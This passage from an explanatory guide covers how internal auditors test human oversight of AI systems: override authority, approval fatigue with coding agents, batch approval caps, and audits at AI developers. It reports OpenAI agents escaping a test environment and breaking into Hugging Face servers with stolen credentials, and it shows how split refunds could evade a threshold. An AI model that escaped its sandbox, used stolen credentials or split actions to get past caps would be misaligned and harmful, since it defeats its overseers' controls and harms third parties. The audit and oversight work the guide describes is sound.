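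The auditor can test the fallback by having staff handle one day's mail without the agent. This may show that the reply templates are out of date, or that only one person still knows how to issue a refund by hand. The firm may not need to answer every email the same day. Staff might have time to answer legal threats, refunds and privacy complaints first and tell everyone else to expect a delay. The auditor should check that staff can pick out the urgent emails themselves, because the agent may be doing this sorting now.

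One successful day doesn't show that staff will stay capable, because skills fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. They warn that an organisation could reach a point where nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it. The firm could have each reviewer write replies unaided for one day a month and track their speed and quality over the year.

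### Do reviewers have the authority to refuse?

The software may let a reviewer reject a draft even when the organisation discourages it. To check for this, the auditor traces what happened after each override. For example, the auditor might find that reviewers overrode 300 drafts in the quarter and managers reversed 45 of those decisions.

| Effect of the override | Overrides | Reversed by a manager |
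|---|---|---|
| Cost the firm money, such as a larger refund | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Cost the firm nothing | 240 | 9 (4%) |

The reviewers have little authority when a correction costs money, although the overall reversal rate of 15% looks unremarkable. The managers may have been right, so someone should judge the 36 cases again without knowing who decided what. If the reviewers were right in 30 of them, the control works only when corrections cost the firm nothing.

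Reviewers who expect a manager to reverse their rejections may stop rejecting drafts, and the records will not show which drafts they would otherwise have rejected. The auditor can look for pressure to approve by comparing reviewers' targets with the time a rejection takes. Each reviewer has half an hour a day for about 16 drafts. Suppose releasing a draft takes one click, while rejecting it takes 12 minutes because the reviewer must write a new reply and fill in a form. If 8% of drafts are wrong, rejecting all of them would take about 15 minutes a day. That leaves 15 minutes to check all 16 drafts, so a reviewer who wants to finish on time will let some bad ones pass.

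Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and having the AI overseen by someone who doesn't benefit when its output goes through. The auditor can check the second point from job descriptions and bonus rules. At the firm, a supervisor whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog shouldn't decide whether a refusal stands.

The auditor should also interview people who refused, and ask what happened in the following week, whether anyone spoke to them about it, and whether they would refuse again. Interviews can reveal pressure that leaves no record, such as a remark in a corridor. The auditor should include people who have left the team and the reviewer who almost never overrides anything. Managers should not attend the interviews, and the report to the board should not identify anyone.

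### What Uber could not show

European courts have had to decide whether a person who approves a machine's decision has taken part in making it. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An ordinary reply to a customer would rarely have such effects, but rejecting a job applicant could.

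In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, they had to look at facts beyond the software's information, so in audit terms the control was well designed.

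The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its risk team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court gives the same wording and notes that the ruling overturned the lower court on this point. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* goes slightly further than the court did, saying it found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. The employees in Kraków may have investigated carefully, but Uber didn't explain how they had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers.

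The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court found enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview doesn't prove that the interviewer could have changed the outcome, so the ruling sets a fairly low bar. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes all four drivers as successful, but BDK Advokati goes through the judgment driver by driver.

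An auditor can apply the court's question before a case reaches a judge. For 20 serious decisions, the auditor checks what the named reviewer looked at, whether anyone contacted the person affected, and what in the record shows that the result could have been different. The firm should also be able to count the cases in which its staff did not follow the software's advice. WageIndicator reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's team talked to a suspended driver and based its decision on that conversation.

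### Later rulings on human involvement

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. Mike explains that under the ruling, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it strongly shapes what a lender does, even if an employee at the lender nominally decides. The weak point an auditor is looking for may therefore be at another company. A bank can't rely on its loan officer's signature to show human oversight if the officer almost always follows the score.

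In 2021, three data protection authorities looked at what reviewers need in order to disagree with a system. Portugal's authority considered a university's plan to use software that scored students' likelihood of cheating in exams. The professors would have had the final say, but they had no guidance on interpreting the scores, and the authority thought they might routinely confirm them. Spain's authority reached the opposite result for the bank Caixabank because its employees used their own judgement on individual credit and pricing decisions. It still fined the bank €6 million for not telling customers enough about the profiling. Italy's authority rejected the delivery company Foodinho's argument that people were involved because employees had set the system's parameters, since those choices didn't put a person into each later decision.

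Mike adopts the legal scholar Sarra's reading that the organisation must prove a specific, material human intervention in the individual decision, and that general monitoring is not enough. Firms have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22, which gives people stronger rights to contest the result. Internal audit should be wary of a claim of human review that appears only in the legal department's papers.

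The largest penalty came this August. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without any human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The decision covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

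Whether Article 22 covers temporary suspensions is unsettled. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court treated Uber's temporary fraud suspensions as reversible and outside Article 22, but the regulator has now taken the opposite view. Until the appeal is over, a firm shouldn't assume that it can leave people out of a decision because the decision can be reversed, and a driver whose suspension is lifted has still lost the income for those days.

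### When an agent asks for approval all day

A reviewer at the firm sees about 16 drafts a day. Someone supervising a coding agent may see that many requests in a few minutes, since the agent can ask permission before each command it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of such requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

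Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one routine request in their coding sessions with a dangerous command made to look ordinary. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which software rather than the user checks the agent's actions, caught 89% regardless of session length.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it wants customers to let the agent run for longer. Paid testers also have less to lose than people working on their own systems. Both factors may exaggerate the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

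The automatic check also misses things. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier test in which the check let through 17% of real actions where the agent had gone too far. Anthropic itself called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

Mitchell and colleagues argued in an August paper that human oversight of agents has problems beyond fatigue. The person using an agent is trying to finish a task while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them. Long use then weakens the skills and awareness the person needs to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers who treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them may end up with agents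 whose plans are easy to approve but hard to check.

This position paper draws on other studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its link from tired approvals to worse training is a warning about what could happen. Some of its evidence, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, is only distantly related to approving an agent's actions. The paper considers the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The steep fall in Anthropic's test after 50 requests is more useful evidence for an auditor.

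### Approving each action or a limited batch

Instead of constantly asking for approval, an agent can work within limits set beforehand and have a person approve its work in batches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, while a few consequential actions still need separate approval.

Suppose an agent proposes 400 changes a day to the firm's order records. Checking each one properly takes a minute, so checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes, and nobody will do that for long. The firm instead requires individual approval only for deletions, refunds above €100 and messages to new addresses, which come to 20 actions a day at two minutes each. A reviewer checks the other 380 in ten batches, spending three minutes on each, which brings the total to 70 minutes a day.

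A reviewer can also see patterns in a batch that don't show in single requests, such as 12 small refunds to the same bank account. But three minutes for 38 changes is less than five seconds each, so the reviewer is likely to miss one wrong digit in one order. Very large batches would lead to something like the sign-offs at Cigna, where a former company doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. Batch approval therefore suits changes that the firm can reverse, and the software must hold the changes until a person has seen them.

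Limits on single actions aren't enough either, because an agent could pay five refunds of €99 without reaching the €100 threshold. The firm should also cap the total for each batch. Each approval should name the recipients and files it covers, as in Zhao's grants, so that the agent can't change them afterwards.

The advantage of approving each action individually is that nothing happens until a person agrees. Capped batches keep much of that advantage because the agent has to wait after each batch. With a cap of €500 on refunds per batch, the agent could have refunded no more than €500 during the 35 minutes the firm took to stop it, as long as nobody approved the next batch in the meantime.

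Workshops run by Faas and colleagues offer modest support for checking an AI's work selectively. Twelve psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The study recorded their experiences but doesn't establish that they caught more errors this way.

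Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines the agent's tools to an isolated area, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. People under pressure may widen the agent's limits until those limits no longer restrict anything. The auditor should compare today's limits with those of six months ago and ask who approved each change.

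The auditor can compare the two arrangements in a copy of the system by having half of the reviewers approve or reject actions one at a time and the other half do so in capped batches. The auditor plants the same harmful actions in both groups' sessions, some early and some after 50 requests. The auditor also has the agent attempt a refund over the limit, a set of small refunds that together exceed the cap, and an action after someone has pressed stop. The software should block all three without relying on anyone to notice.

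## Can internal audit be independent, skilled and quick enough?

An auditor who plants harmful actions in a copy of a system needs access to it, the skill to build the test, and enough independence that no manager can cancel the test. These requirements are modest at a firm that uses AI to answer customer email, but much harder to meet at a company that builds AI models, where the systems are secret, few auditors understand them, and a new model may come out before the audit report on the last one.

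### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nevertheless need one. Based on public information, none of them seemed to have one.

The main argument is that directors usually work part-time and learn about the company's risks from the executives they are supposed to supervise, who may leave out bad news. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

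Schuett sees two further benefits. Auditors would look for weak practices that other staff have little reason to find. Developers often test their own models for dangerous abilities, and the testers may want the release to go ahead. An auditor could ask which abilities nobody tested and challenge convenient interpretations of the results. Internal audit could also be a contact for an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe and whose boss threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer's concerns would reach the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

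The evidence for the value of internal audit comes from other industries, where studies have linked it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But auditors may not have caused these improvements, because well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. Schuett also concedes that audits cause friction, and that one could have delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 by weeks or months. The counterargument is that haste costs money too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. An internal auditor might well have missed those mistakes, so the example is better evidence that errors are expensive than that audits prevent them.

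### What to cover

Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a function. Gomez and colleagues take up that question, starting with what to audit.

| Subject of the audit | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | Suggested timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Fast | High | Quarterly or half-yearly when events justify it |
| The systems around it, such as logs and access controls | Moderately | Medium | Yearly, with continuous automated tests |
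| Governance, such as who may approve a release | Slowly | Low | Yearly |

Findings about governance stay valid longest because companies rarely change who may decide what. They are also the cheapest to obtain, so a developer may be tempted to audit only governance. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, an American credit bureau that had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not patched a known flaw.

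Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filter for conversations about biological weapons was off for 11 months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. The lapse covered about 133 million exchanges. A setting for internal use had disabled both the filter and the log of its alerts, so the log gave no sign of trouble. Anthropic found the problem itself and published it. An auditor could have found it in the first month by listing every route to the models and sending through each one a harmless message that should trigger the filter.

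### Marking the company's own work

Auditors who work for the company they audit can be accused of lacking independence. Having them report to the board helps, but Schuett accepts that this is not enough, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who don't formally report to them. A board can look for signs of this influence, such as audits that management asked to postpone or findings that were rated lower in the final report than in the draft.

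Bringing in outsiders for the most important tests also helps. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit. Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but people outside it may not trust their findings. A hired firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may also sell consultancy to the same client, and the company has to share its secrets more widely. In a co-sourced function, the company employs the head of audit, who plans the work and calls in specialists where needed. Gomez and colleagues prefer this arrangement for its flexibility, although it takes more coordination. A company can also change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

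In 2025 Anthropic had both an internal stress-testing team and an outside reviewer, METR, examine its report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But the company decides whether to invite such a reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so by August 2026, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

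### METR's verdict on Anthropic's August report

Anthropic has set a threshold for the speed of its research, the point at which AI helps it make two years of progress in one. It plans to have stronger security and monitoring by then. In its August risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

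METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR acknowledged that it might overstate the general speed-up. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

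Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

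Both concerns are reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Before publication, an internal auditor could compare every claim in the public report with the private version. The auditor could then tell the board, which can read the evidence that the public can't, where the public report is more reassuring.

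### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

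According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company told him orally, without details, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

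OpenAI says its investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) also quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

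Internal audit could make such disputes easier to settle. Before an outside review begins, internal auditors can check that the company has written down what staff may share, which channel they may use, and who approves exceptions. The board could also have them examine the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with outside reviewers. If the company has good grounds for the dismissal, that examination would let it show them without publishing secrets.

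### Finding people with the skills

Schuett found few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit. A company can train auditors in AI or train AI specialists to audit, and Schuett recommends doing both. The two groups tend to make different mistakes. An auditor from finance may accept a meaningless test score because the paperwork is in order, while an engineer may find a real flaw and leave no evidence that anyone else can check. Putting an auditor and an engineer on every audit helps with both problems.

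Some tests require rarer skills. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic and found weaknesses in its internal monitoring of AI agents.

The head of audit should measure the team's skill as well. A colleague can plant ten faults in a test copy of the system, such as a missing log entry or a reviewer's account with too many permissions, and count how many the team reports. If the team finds all the governance faults but none of the technical ones, the head of audit knows to bring in a technical specialist.

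### Keeping up with new models

Gomez and colleagues put major model releases roughly 110 days apart, or about three a year, so a yearly audit of model behaviour would examine only one of them. They suggest adding rapid reviews, which answer a narrow question in six to eight weeks after an incident or an unexpected change. If a review starts on release day, its findings describe the newest model for 54 to 68 days after it ends. The auditor can give only limited assurance from such a short review and should say so in the report.

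The audit plan also has to keep up with changing risks. The IIA requires auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. Risks can change even within three months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

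Continuous auditing uses software to test a control all the time. At the email firm, a program could match the day's deliveries against the reviewers' releases every night. It would have exposed the weekend of automatic sending by Sunday morning, without giving the reviewers extra forms to fill in. But somebody has to check the program too, or a broken test will look like a clean result. The auditor can plant one unapproved test email a week and confirm that the program reports it.

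AI may speed up some of this work. Clubic reports that Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a section of the August risk report on the danger of models going astray. With access to much of the company's internal messages and source code, it finished in 24 minutes. Its review described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what the company believed, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. This is a useful first check but not an independent one, because Anthropic built the reviewer and the section was about models like it.

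### Letting auditors see secrets

Each person with access to a developer's most sensitive systems adds to the risk of a leak. Clubic reports that in April 2026 workers at a data-labelling contractor exploited a flaw to obtain a key to an unreleased Anthropic model. They kept their access for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which closed it within 90 minutes.

Gomez and colleagues propose tiered access, under which each auditor sees only what the test requires. Generalists read policies, governance documents and financial records through ordinary company systems. Technical specialists examine model weights or the results of dangerous-capability tests in a "clean room", an environment with no outside connection and no way to copy data out. The company records everything they do there. It can also limit how long they have access and how many queries they run, as OpenAI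 did when Apollo Research inspected the private reasoning of two OpenAI models.

An auditor who is allowed to see only policies can assess how a control is designed but not whether it works in practice. If the company refuses even clean-room access, the auditor should state in the report to the board what they could not see and which conclusions are weaker as a result.

### What published audits have found

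Few companies publish internal audit reports, but public auditors publish theirs. In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national auditor, reported on nine algorithms that government bodies used for tasks such as awarding housing benefit and matching traffic fines to addresses (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Three algorithms met every basic requirement. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The police had no check for bias in a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely.

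The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine failed to meet basic requirements. The government had no set of such requirements, so the auditors first had to write one in consultation with the organisations concerned. They chose the nine algorithms through a risk analysis, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole government. The most common fault concerned access to the systems, and it was also one of the easiest to test for. Any internal auditor can ask for the list of accounts that can reach a system and compare it with the current staff list.

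In October 2024, the same auditor counted at least 120 AI systems in government. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* reports that in almost half of the cases, the organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit describes an enforcement workbook that went unused, which suggests similar neglect.

Published reviews of AI developers are newer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR called the assessment a pilot and acknowledged that it was not designed to hold the companies robustly to account. METR also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed no additional information that mattered to its conclusions, a disclosure worth copying.

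### Rating and reporting a finding

The auditor should rate each finding so that the board knows what to read first. The number of failures in a sample is a poor guide to how serious a weakness is, so the rating should reflect the harm the weakness could do and how many cases it could reach. The board should approve the rating definitions before the audit begins.

After the lapse with its filter, for example, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the affected exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. People read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because finding one fault that had long gone unnoticed made it more likely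 that there were others.

Each finding also needs an owner, a deadline and a statement of what evidence will close it. Three findings from the email firm might look like this:

| Finding | Rating | Owner | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor can turn on automatic sending without consent | High | Head of IT | An attempt from a supervisor's account fails, and every delivery in the next quarter matches an earlier release |
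| Stopping the agent took 35 minutes | High | Operations manager | An unannounced drill takes less than eight minutes and 20 seconds |
| The log loses entries when the software restarts | Medium | Head of IT | The auditor restarts a test copy several times and finds every entry |

Managers can correct the facts in a draft report, but the auditor decides the rating. If managers accept a weakness that the head of audit considers too dangerous, the IIA's Standards require the head of audit to raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The Dutch auditors had nobody inside the police to do this. They publicly called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying, and asked the responsible minister to make both organisations deal with the risks.

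### Retesting the fix

Managers who accept a recommendation have promised to act on it, but they may not do so. The New York department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but it isn't yet clear how many it will carry out. Suppose the email firm's managers report that they have closed 18 of 20 findings, and the auditor retests those 18 and finds that five of the fixes don't work. The firm has then closed 13 findings, or 65%, rather than the 90% its managers reported.

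A fix has to run for a while before a retest can show much. If a control operates once a month, three months without a failure rule out only failure rates of 63% or more at 95% confidence, and a year without one rules out 22% or more. The auditor can report after a week that the new design is sound, but should leave the finding open until the control has operated often enough to test. It also helps to recreate the conditions of the original failure, for example by testing a fix for weekend approvals at a weekend.

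METR's work at Anthropic shows that a weakness can remain after a correction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR took them into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but still objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR reported a similar pattern in November, when it found research moving about twice as fast although AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training on its own.

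### When an auditor must not run the test

Auditors who help build a control have a stake in its success. The IIA's Standards presume that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This matters for AI developers that recruit auditors from their own safety teams. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for such recruits.

It is harder to judge whether auditors can test a control they have advised on. If the audit department has advised on a control and later has to test it, the Standards require the head of audit to confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity, and to choose the testers accordingly. The head of audit can ask whether a tester would be judging their own decision. An auditor who explained to the IT department what a log should contain can probably test the log. An auditor who chose the €100 limit above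 which refunds need individual approval should leave that test to a colleague. If the head of audit chose the limit, nobody in the department should test it, because they all work for the head of audit.

Recommendations can create the same conflict. An auditor who tells the IT department exactly which settings to change will later be checking settings they chose. A recommendation that any reviewer must be able to pause the agent within a minute leaves the method to the managers, and the auditor can test it with a stopwatch.
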